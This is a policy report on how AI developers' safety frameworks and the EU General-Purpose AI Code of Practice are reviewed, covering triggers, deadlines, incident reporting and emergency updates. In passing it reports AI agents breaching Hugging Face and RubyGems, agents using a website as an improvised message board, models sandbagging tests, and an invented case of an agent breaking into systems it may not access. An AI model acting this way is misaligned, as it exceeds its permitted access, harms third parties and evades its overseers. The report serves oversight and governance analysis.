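# Review mechanisms for AI safety frameworks, including emergency review after serious incidents

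## What a safety framework is, and what can be reviewed

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models sets out how it assesses and responds to severe risks from those models. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

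A safety framework goes out of date quickly because models gain new abilities, attackers find new methods, and the science behind the tests is unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a field without a stable scientific consensus. Review mechanisms are rules that require somebody to re-examine a framework on a fixed date, after something has gone wrong, or both. Most general risk management standards treat "monitoring and review" as an activity that runs alongside every stage of the work. The paper leaves monitoring and review out of its survey of unsolved problems to keep the survey manageable.

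### What the document contains

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) divides the ideal contents of a safety framework into four parts. The developer identifies the risks, states how much risk it will accept and how it will measure it, names its safeguards, and says who makes decisions. The framework centres on if-then pairs, which require a measure of protection to reach a matching level if a measure of danger reaches a certain level. Stelling and colleagues want developers to commit to pausing development or deployment if they cannot achieve that protection.

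Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in its version 3.1 of April 2026, shows how the parts fit together. It covers four areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale
- the automation of AI research, together with misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its makers did not intend)

For these areas the company defines Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to open a path to severe harm. Before the first external release of a new model, it normally runs "early warning evaluations" to test how close the model is to a level. It also sets alert thresholds, meant to keep a model from crossing a level unnoticed between rounds of testing.

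When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. Most plans rely on two kinds of safeguard: security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and deployment measures such as safety training and monitoring of use. If the model reaches a Critical Capability Level, the company must draw on a safety case when it judges the remaining risk. A safety case is a checkable argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

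An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave the decision on general release to "the appropriate corporate governance body" (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged the 2026 update an improvement overall but found its new governance section thin, with much still left to internal judgment. OpenAI's framework is more specific about roles. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

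Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider what other publicly available models can do when it judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. This makes some sense, since releasing a model adds little risk if attackers can already use an equally capable one with few safeguards. But the standard can then fall without any change to the framework's text, and a reviewer who only compares the old text with the new one would miss it. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards collectively.

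### From company promise to legal duty

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind's first version dates from May 2024, according to its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*. More companies published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit that month. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

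These documents were voluntary, and a company could rewrite its own at any time. Legislators then built on them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A developer can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to give its framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that it also allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though they consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation.

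The law is still changing. In November 2026 California released "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in the laboratories.

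A company that is legally required to follow its own safety framework still writes the text, so it can reduce what a regulator can fine it for by softening a commitment. Outsiders therefore have reason to watch the revisions as closely as the company's conduct. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that without a log of changes an outsider can hardly tell whether a company is honestly adapting its framework or backing away from its commitments.

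Anthropic's policy shows how much a revision can change. According to GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0, of February 2026, was a comprehensive rewrite. The next version clarified that the company remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its changes, with reasons, and for most recent versions it offers a marked-up comparison with the previous text. The history shows no such comparison for version 3.0, the largest change, though the company explains its reasons in a separate post.

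### Three objects of review

When people call for "a review" after an AI accident, they may mean a review of the developer's framework, of the code or law that requires the framework, or of the accident itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports one such accident, in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It also reports that OpenAI was afterwards rewriting its framework, the Preparedness Framework.

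A review of the incident would examine how the model came to attack another company's systems and which barriers failed. A review of OpenAI's framework would assess whether the document had covered that kind of danger and required adequate safeguards against it. A review of the law would assess whether the rules set the right requirements for every developer, including those that had no incident. The framework belongs to OpenAI, while only a public authority or a legislature can change the law. Several parties, including the victim, may have a claim to examine the incident.

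Reviewers can examine whether the framework itself is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The EU code includes both in what it calls a framework assessment. The two answers can differ. In October 2024, Anthropic published a check of its own adherence and reported, among other lapses, that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal. A company could also keep every promise in a weak framework and still have a disaster.

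Checking adherence also requires precise commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. The best score was 34 per cent, for Anthropic, and the median was 18 per cent. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" qualify important decisions, including the decision to pause. The scores measure what the documents commit to, not what the companies do. The benchmark also comes from earlier work by some of the same people, and several frameworks have changed since. These limits do not affect the point about wording, because no reviewer can establish that a company failed to do what it said it "may consider".

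Testing a new model differs from any of these reviews. When Google DeepMind runs its early warning evaluations, it applies its framework and takes the thresholds as given, while reviewers of the framework judge whether those thresholds are set correctly.

### The calendar and the trigger

A periodic review is due after a fixed time, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A major advantage is that nobody has to admit to a problem before the review can begin, but anything that happens between scheduled reviews has to wait for the next one.

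OpenAI's framework illustrates the gap. OpenAI revised it in April 2025, for the first time since its launch in December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In the revision, OpenAI stated that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The top threshold, "Critical", called for a halt to further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it had not yet written. Less than seventeen months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. A review every two years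 would have come too late to write the missing standard before a model reached the threshold.

A yearly review can be too slow even for a framework's text. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, the fifth version in under five months. Some of the changes were small clarifications, but an outsider who read the policy every January would not have seen the rewrite or any of the later changes until the following January.

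A triggered review starts in response to an event or new information. It can be fast and focus on the problem, but it happens only if there is an event and someone is willing to recognise it as a trigger. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to review its categories of risk "periodically or when we learn significant new information". This covers both scheduled and triggered reviews, but it gives no interval and does not say who decides what is significant. Triggered reviews can miss a slow decline, such as a safety team losing influence or exceptions becoming routine, because it produces no event. Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, are easy to dismiss for the same reason.

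Two further difficulties are particular to AI. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, but some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to try again. They also mention sandbagging, where a model conceals what it can do during a test. If the trigger is a test result, a model that sandbags may never set it off.

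The two methods therefore need each other, and there is a case for adding a faster one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose periodic deep assessments for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, triggered reviews for new releases and serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring for what changes fastest. They also propose listing the assumptions behind each finding and treating the finding as lapsed when those assumptions no longer hold. Much of this has yet to be tried on AI companies.

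### Incident reports, audits and investigations

An incident report is a notice to an authority that something has happened and may need to be examined. The developer usually writes it soon after the event, from what it knows at the time, so the report may be wrong about the cause, especially when the deadline is short.

An audit compares a company's claims and practices with a standard, which may be the company's own framework, a regulation or good industry practice. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, along with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An audit can take place whether or not an accident has happened.

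An investigation starts with an event and works back to its causes. It includes a root cause analysis, which looks beyond the immediate trigger for underlying reasons. If a model escaped through a badly configured server, an investigator would ask why nobody checked the configuration, and perhaps why the test needed a network connection at all. In aviation, public investigation boards establish why an accident happened and recommend changes, without punishing anyone.

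An auditor who measures a company against its framework can correctly report that the company complied, even if an accident happens the next day, whereas an investigator can conclude that the framework itself was at fault.

### Six questions for every case

Review schemes in AI and other industries use terms inconsistently, so this report compares them by asking the same six questions about each.

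1. What starts the review? It may be a date, an accident, a near miss or a new ability in a model. A narrow definition is easier to enforce and lets more through.
2. Who starts it? If the developer alone judges whether the trigger has occurred, the party with the most to lose from a review controls the way in.
3. By when must it begin, and by when must it end? A deadline for starting means little if the review can stay open for years.
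4. Who carries it out? It could be the company's own staff, a reviewer whom the company pays, or a public body. There are intermediate arrangements. Since April 2026 Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company created to keep it to its public mission, to request external review of the company's risk reports. The trust can also approve the choice of reviewers.
5. With what powers? A reviewer may be able to demand documents, question staff, test the model or stop its use, or may have to take what the company offers. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. They place the best current practice on the lowest, where the auditor leans most heavily on information from the company, and they consider the top two not yet feasible.
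6. What must follow? The possible duties include publishing the findings, answering the recommendations, changing the framework and halting a model. In some schemes nothing has to follow at all.

Anthropic's October 2024 check of its compliance with its own safety policy can serve as an example. It coincided with a new version of the policy after the first year. Anthropic started the review, chose its timing and carried it out, so the question of powers over an unwilling party did not arise. The company published its lapses, which suggests it was not trying to hide them, and judged for itself that they posed minimal risk. It also decided how to respond. It promised to track compliance better, and after evaluations came three days late, it extended the interval between them from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That reasoning may well be correct, but nobody outside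 the company had to agree with it.

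## When a developer must reassess its framework under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the makers of the most advanced models on the European market. Article 55 states these duties briefly, and the Code of Practice gives companies a detailed way to meet them. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives) confirmed that it was adequate for this purpose.

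Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had not signed any part of the code by the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

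*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides its Safety and Security chapter into ten commitments, and most commitments into numbered measures. Measure 1.3 requires developers to review their safety frameworks. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters explain that they assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

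### The 12-month limit and the earlier trigger

Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must assess its framework every 12 months. It must do so sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined, or will materially undermine, the framework's adequacy or the signatory's adherence to it.

The 12 months run from the day the company places "the model" on the market. This is clear enough for a company with one model, but on the strictest reading a company with four releases a year might have to do four assessments. The drafters more likely intended one assessment a year, since each signatory has one framework for all its models. The measure also does not specify whether an early assessment restarts the count. A model used only internally has no market date, so only the trigger can start an assessment for a developer that has not yet released anything.

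Measure 1.3 gives three examples of reasonable grounds, and the list is open-ended.

1. The company is about to change how it develops models, and can foresee that the risk from at least one of them will become unacceptable. A plan to let a model run its own training experiments with little supervision might qualify.
2. Serious incidents or near misses have occurred that probably indicate an unacceptable risk from at least one of the company's models. They may involve its own models or "similar models".
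3. The risk itself has changed materially or is likely to. Somebody may have found a way around a safeguard, for instance, or a model may have gained new abilities or tendencies.

Whether a developer must reassess depends heavily on what counts as "acceptable" risk, which each company defines for itself. Measure 4.1 constrains that definition somewhat by requiring measurable risk tiers, a safety margin and a written justification. Still, a company that sets generous limits can sincerely conclude after an incident that the risk remains within them.

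The phrase "similar models" extends the trigger to other companies' accidents. A model counts as similar if the signatory would assume, from the public and private information it has, that the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting are materially the same as those of its own model. If a competitor's model breaks out of a test environment, every signatory with a similar model should consider whether its own framework would have prevented the escape.

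A signatory may not learn much about a competitor's accident, because companies send their incident reports to the AI Office and national authorities, under the Act's confidentiality rules, not to one another. The AI Office can pass on relevant information, which signatories must then take into account when they identify risks. Otherwise, they depend on what the competitor, the victim or the press publishes. Near misses are especially hard to learn about from outside because often there is no victim.

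### What the assessment covers

An assessment has two parts. In the adequacy part, the company judges whether the processes and measures in its framework suit the risks from its models. It has to consider how it develops, releases and uses those models now, and how it expects them to be developed, released and used over the next 12 months.

An assessment of OpenAI's framework in April 2026 would have had to cover a future period that included the date when Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The assessors could have forecast badly. But Measure 1.1 also requires the framework to include the company's estimates of when a model will exceed the highest risk tier its existing models have reached, along with the assumptions behind those estimates, so a bad forecast would at least be on record.

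In the adherence part, the company lists every time it has departed from its framework since the last assessment, and explains why. It also identifies what it must do to keep following the framework. If the company finds a risk of further lapses in either step, it must draw up a remediation plan.

Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 would belong in the adherence part of the assessment, and the length of the interval between evaluations would belong in the adequacy part. Separating them is useful because a company can end a breach by relaxing the rule it broke, and an assessor should then have to defend the relaxed rule on its merits.

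### The new version and the notice

After an assessment, the signatory must make any appropriate update "without undue delay". The framework must also remain "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as at the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. A framework can therefore fall below this standard even if the signatory's own models have not changed.

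Every update needs a changelog with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the framework changed. This addresses the complaint by Stelling and colleagues about revisions without a log of changes, at least for the regulator. The public may see less, because Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

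Measure 1.4 gives the company five business days to provide the AI Office with the unredacted framework or update. The five days begin once the document has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require, so two months of waiting for board approval would not count toward the deadline.

The notice covers the framework and its updates, but not the assessment. If a company assesses its framework after an accident and finds no changes are needed, it has no new version to send, so the AI Office may never hear of the assessment unless it asks. However, Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of key risk management decisions and provide that information on request.

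### How an incident reaches the framework

Measure 1.3 covers the whole framework, but most incidents first affect the company's view of a single model, through Measures 1.2 and 7.6.

Under Measure 1.2, a signatory continuously assesses the risks from each model. It runs lighter tests at trigger points it has defined in advance, such as a certain amount of training or a new group of users. It also monitors the model after release and considers information about serious incidents. Depending on the results, it may have to broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full risk assessment. In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable, and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again.

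The results of a full assessment go into a Model Report, a document about a particular model that the AI Office receives by the time of release. The company has to explain in it why the risks from the model are acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. Measure 7.6 requires an update when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The examples are:

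- One of the conditions that the company listed in advance has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training or access to new tools.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New research or better tests suggest that the earlier risk assessment was materially wrong.

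The company should complete an update "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it. Before releasing a deliberate change to the model, however, it must finish both the risk assessment and the updated report. The company then gives the AI Office the new report within five business days of approving it. It may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report immediately.

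Measure 7.6 also requires signatories to send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. A signatory can skip the update if the model has not changed, if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as no more dangerous than one that has already passed assessment. The AI Office may therefore receive two reports on a leading model between one scheduled framework assessment and the next.

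Measures 1.3 and 7.6 both cover near misses, but their wording differs. Under Measure 1.3, the incident or near miss must be "likely to indicate" that the risk is unacceptable. The corresponding example in Measure 7.6 has no such qualification, although the general test of whether the justification has been undermined still applies. A near miss is therefore somewhat more likely to lead to a change in a Model Report than to a review of the framework.

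This difference is defensible. If a safeguard on one model was badly configured, the company can repair it and correct the Model Report, and the framework may still be sound. But the company might wrongly treat a fault in the framework as a fault in the model. The code has no automatic step for escalating an incident from the model to the framework, so someone inside the company has to notice that the framework is at fault.

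### Serious incidents and near misses

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code's glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise".

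It is unclear whether a cyberattack counts as a serious incident under the Code. Measure 9.3 sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", including attacks and the theft of a model's weights. But the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention such breaches, and the glossary gives that definition precedence over any competing reading. A company could argue that an intrusion that caused no death, disruption, rights infringement or serious damage was not a serious incident, so the deadline did not apply.

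Specialists have not settled which events count as serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the breach of Hugging Face reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover even that breach. They add that cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents under the Commission's guidelines, but the guidelines are not binding.

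The argument matters less for framework reviews than for incident reports. An intrusion that did no serious damage may still have been able to do it, which makes it a near miss. The company might then have reasonable grounds to reassess its framework even if it has no duty to report the event.

The Commission's other guidance has mostly been about paperwork. On 4 November 2025 it published a template for reporting serious incidents involving systemic-risk models, which follows the code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Its longer draft guidance of September 2025 covered Article 73, a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in sensitive areas. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the draft did not address the duty for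 general-purpose models, and advised companies subject to both regimes to align their reporting where possible.

The rules fairly clearly cover accidents during internal testing. Recent accidents have made this question urgent. Recital 115 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and Commitment 9 also covers a model's entire life.

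### What the company reports, and when

Commitment 9 requires signatories to look for serious incidents as well as report them. Under Measure 9.1, they review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also help users and the companies that build on their models to report incidents.

The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm. It runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonably likely suspicion is enough. The company has, save in exceptional circumstances:

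- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations

The initial report contains the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. The company also describes its response and recommends any action the authorities should take. The company can leave gaps in the report but must mark them.

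The company must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days after resolution and adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. Under Measure 9.4, the company must keep its documentation for at least five years.

In its root cause analysis, the company must describe the model's outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them. Measure 9.2 lists inputs and failed or circumvented safeguards as examples of these factors, but does not mention staffing, deadlines, or a manager's decision to waive a test. The list is not exhaustive, so a thorough company would include these, but a company could also give only a competent technical account of what the model did. That would be of limited use to anyone reviewing the framework, which largely sets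 out who decides what and when.

An incident counts as resolved when the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The 60 days therefore begin only once the company has acted. There is no limit on how long this can take, although having to report every four weeks makes it awkward to leave a case open indefinitely.

### An invented case

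Suppose a developer called Tarn placed a model on the EU market on 1 February 2027. In March it gave the model new tools for exploring computer networks. An energy consultancy uses an agent (a program that lets the model act on its own over many steps) to find savings for clients. One client is a flower grower whose control systems the agent is not allowed to access.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the code requires |
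|---|---|---|
| 3 May | The agent breaks into the grower's control system and switches off the ventilation. The season's stock dies. | Tarn does not yet know, so no deadline runs. |
| 6 May | The consultancy alerts Tarn, which finds matching activity in its logs. | The reporting deadlines start. |
| 7 May | Tarn disables the network tools for all customers. | Measure 4.2 requires action if the risk is not acceptable, with no number of days. |
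| 11 May | Tarn sends the initial report. | This is the last day of the five-day limit. |
| 8 June | Tarn sends an intermediate report with early findings on the cause. | This is the last day of the four-week limit. |
| 14 June | Tarn decides that it has reasonable grounds to doubt its framework and begins an assessment. | Measure 1.3 sets no number of days for starting. |
| 30 June | Tarn completes a new risk assessment of a retrained model and approves the updated Model Report. | Both must precede the model's release. |
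| 1 July | Tarn releases the retrained model. It has already compensated the grower, and treats the incident as resolved. | The 60 days for the final report start. |
| 7 July | Tarn sends the Model Report to the AI Office. | This is the last of five business days. |
| 30 August | Tarn sends the final report with the root cause analysis. | This is the last of the 60 days. |
| 10 September | Tarn finishes its framework assessment. | Measure 1.3 sets no number of days for finishing. |
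| 30 September | Tarn's board approves a new version of the framework. | The update must follow the assessment "without undue delay". |
| 7 October | Tarn sends the new version to the AI Office. | This is the last of five business days. |

The dead plants amount to serious harm to property, so the event is a serious incident whether or not a cybersecurity breach counts as one. Tarn would have had until 21 May for property damage alone, but the breach brings the deadline forward to 11 May.

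Tarn's assessors find failures of both adequacy and adherence. The framework is inadequate because it treats hacking as something a malicious customer asks for, but here the model broke in without being asked, as a step in an ordinary job. The new version adds tests for this. Tarn also failed to adhere to its framework when it released the network tools in March without the required fresh evaluation, which calls for a remediation plan.

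Tarn took 147 days to go from the first alert to a new framework. All but one of its reports to the AI Office concerned the incident or the model. Tarn made the decisions that changed the framework between 14 June and 30 September, and none of them had a fixed deadline. It could instead have attributed the break-in to a fault in one model, retrained that model, filed its reports and left the framework unchanged until 1 February 2028, almost nine months after the alert. The AI Office would then have had to show that Tarn had reasonable grounds to act sooner.

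A competitor with a similar model might also have had grounds to reassess its framework, but it would probably never have known if Tarn and the grower had settled quietly.

### How much depends on the developer

Under the "reasonable grounds" wording, a signatory cannot escape the duty just by failing to form a belief that a sensible person with the same facts would have formed. The difficulty is that the AI Office has to find out facts the company already has.

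Companies make a similar judgment about incident reports, as a case from 2026 shows. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI also had not reported another case, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board, though it had reported the breach of Hugging Face.

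Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading the duty to report narrowly. This inference is plausible but does not establish a violation. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI was right, there may have been nothing to report. For a framework review, however, it matters more whether the agents acted in ways that OpenAI had not anticipated in its framework, which could be true even if nobody was harmed.

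A second weakness is that Measure 1.3, unlike Commitment 9, sets no deadline in days for starting or finishing a triggered assessment. The only fixed deadline is the yearly assessment, so if an accident happens a month after the last one, a slow company can take most of a year to finish the triggered assessment. The phrase "without undue delay" applies to the update that follows the assessment, not to the assessment itself.

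The code also leaves the assessment to the company. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to divide responsibility for risk among oversight, ownership, support and assurance. Under the arrangement that the code presumes to be sufficient, the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. Someone else must assure the board, or another suitable independent body, that the company's processes are adequate. These separations are sensible, and a company that takes them seriously will get a more honest assessment. But the code calls for internal assurance, with external assurance only "as appropriate", and Measure 1.3 does not specify an assessor. The code does bring in independent outsiders to evaluate models and review security, but their reviews do not have to cover whether the framework was adequate.

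Near misses can trigger a framework assessment or a Model Report update, and signatories must consider them when identifying risks, but they have no reporting deadline of their own. The AI Office learns about them mainly when a signatory includes them in a Model Report or connects them with a later serious incident. A regulator might learn more about a framework from ten near misses without an accident than from one accident, but under the code the signatory can be the only one that knows the near misses happened.

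### Reasons for the flexibility

Some of this looseness is deliberate. The science is unsettled, and signatories differ in size and in what their models can do. The chapter's recitals call for scrutiny proportionate to the risk and for interpreting the rules in light of their purpose as the technology changes. A detailed list of events that trigger a review would be easier to enforce but also easier to evade, and a list written in July 2025 probably would not have included agents using a stranger's website as a message board.

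The law also limited the drafters, who describe "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in their statement. The code is a way of complying with Article 55, and the duty quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* covers "relevant information about serious incidents". A separate duty to report near misses would have gone beyond that text, which is probably why the code has none. Companies also had a say in the drafting, and because signing is voluntary, a stricter code might have had fewer signatories.

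A good argument against a short deadline for finishing an assessment is that a company that must reach a verdict in two weeks will reach a shallow one. Tarn could not have known on 11 May that its framework was wrong about hacking, because it did not yet know what the model had done. The argument is much weaker against a deadline for starting the assessment or giving a provisional view. Commitment 9 already solves the same problem for incident reports by having the company send what it knows by a fixed date, mark what is missing and complete the account later. The drafters could have applied that method to framework assessments without rushing companies.

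Few people have both the skill and the independence to serve as outside assessors, which is part of the case against using them. This shortage does not justify leaving the choice wholly to the company after an accident has already cast doubt on its judgment.

Some gaps could be closed without changing the code's text. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce on applying the code coherently, and could use it to agree on what counts as reasonable grounds and how long an assessment should take. The drafters also wanted the code to be revised regularly, with emergency updates in very rare cases.

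### What the AI Office can enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, which may well be a greater threat than a fine to a company that depends on selling access to its models.

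The power to request information is the most directly relevant to framework reviews. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that under Article 91 the Commission can require any documents and other information it needs to check compliance with Article 55. A request must set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. In Tarn's case, the Commission could ask for the record of the framework assessment, or ask why there was none.

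The AI Office used this power within weeks. It sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One group of requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. According to Fischer and Presta, by the end of November the AI Office had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach after judging OpenAI's disclosure insufficient.

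A regulator can only ask about events it has reason to suspect, and two of the channels the AI Office has opened could alert it to them. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous tool for people with inside knowledge, including engineers and contractors, and a complaints procedure for companies that build on someone else's model. An engineer who thinks management has dismissed a near miss can use the anonymous tool. A member of the public is in a weaker position because the general complaints tool does not cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55.

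Staffing is another limit. The drafters wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone. The EU added 38 people to the whole office in summer 2026, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

These powers let the Commission enforce the Act directly and the code only indirectly. A signatory that skips a framework assessment has broken a voluntary commitment. To fine it, the Commission would have to show that the company had failed in its duties under the Act, and the missing assessment would be evidence of that. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance either. Meta has not signed the code, so it has no obligation to follow Measure 1.3. If its models fall under Article 55, it must still manage their risks and report serious incidents, but it can propose its own method and a timetable for reviewing that method.

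## How the EU code itself is revised, and the proposal for emergency updates

The code requires companies to assess their frameworks every 12 months, and they do so against the code's current text. If that text is out of date, a company can pass its own assessment and still be badly prepared. The code therefore needs review too, but the rules for reviewing it are much less detailed than the rules for companies.

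### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 56(6) of the EU AI Act, the Commission and the AI Board regularly monitor and evaluate whether codes of practice achieve their objectives. The Commission also assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the result. Under Article 56(8), the AI Office must, "as appropriate", encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes, particularly as technical standards emerge.

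Neither paragraph sets an interval for reviews or names an event that would start one. Neither allows the AI Office to rewrite the code alone. The Office can only "encourage and facilitate", because many parties help to write a code and companies choose whether to sign it.

The European Commission states on its questions-and-answers page about the code that the AI Office will review the code "at least every two years". It lists three possible reasons for a formal update: new technology, a change in the risks, and experience with applying the Act. A serious incident could come under either of the last two. If the two years run from publication, the first review is due by 10 July 2027. But the page sets no deadline for finishing a review, and a review need not lead to a new text.

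### Appendix 2 of the third draft

The experts who led the drafting wanted something faster to exist alongside the regular review. They described it in Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which came out on 11 March 2025. The appendix was a recommendation to the AI Office and imposed nothing on companies. It had three parts:

1. A regular review every two years would allow a comprehensive overhaul. The AI Office would assess whether the new code was adequate, and companies could then sign it.
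2. Between reviews, the AI Office would issue guidance, so that companies could read the code in light of current best practice and new standards.
3. Emergency updates would change the code itself "in a shorter timeframe".

Under the proposal, an emergency update would have to be necessary to prevent "an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm", or to reduce the effects of such harm. Once the update was in place, the AI Office would review whether it had been necessary. The drafters said they had not worked out the rest, and asked for suggestions by 30 March on the mechanism and on which body should enact the updates.

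This is a very high threshold. A single death can make an event a serious incident under the AI Act, but it would not be large-scale harm. Even the breach of Hugging Face would probably not have met the threshold. However, the trigger does not require an accident. Suppose researchers found an easy way to strip the safeguards against biological weapons from every leading model, and the method was spreading online. Nobody would have been hurt yet, but an emergency update could require every signatory to disable the affected function within a day.

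Checking the update afterwards makes sense when there is no time to check it before. But the check in the appendix is rather weak, because it has no deadline and the appendix does not say that an unnecessary update would lapse. If the AI Office turned out to issue the updates, it would also be reviewing its own decision.

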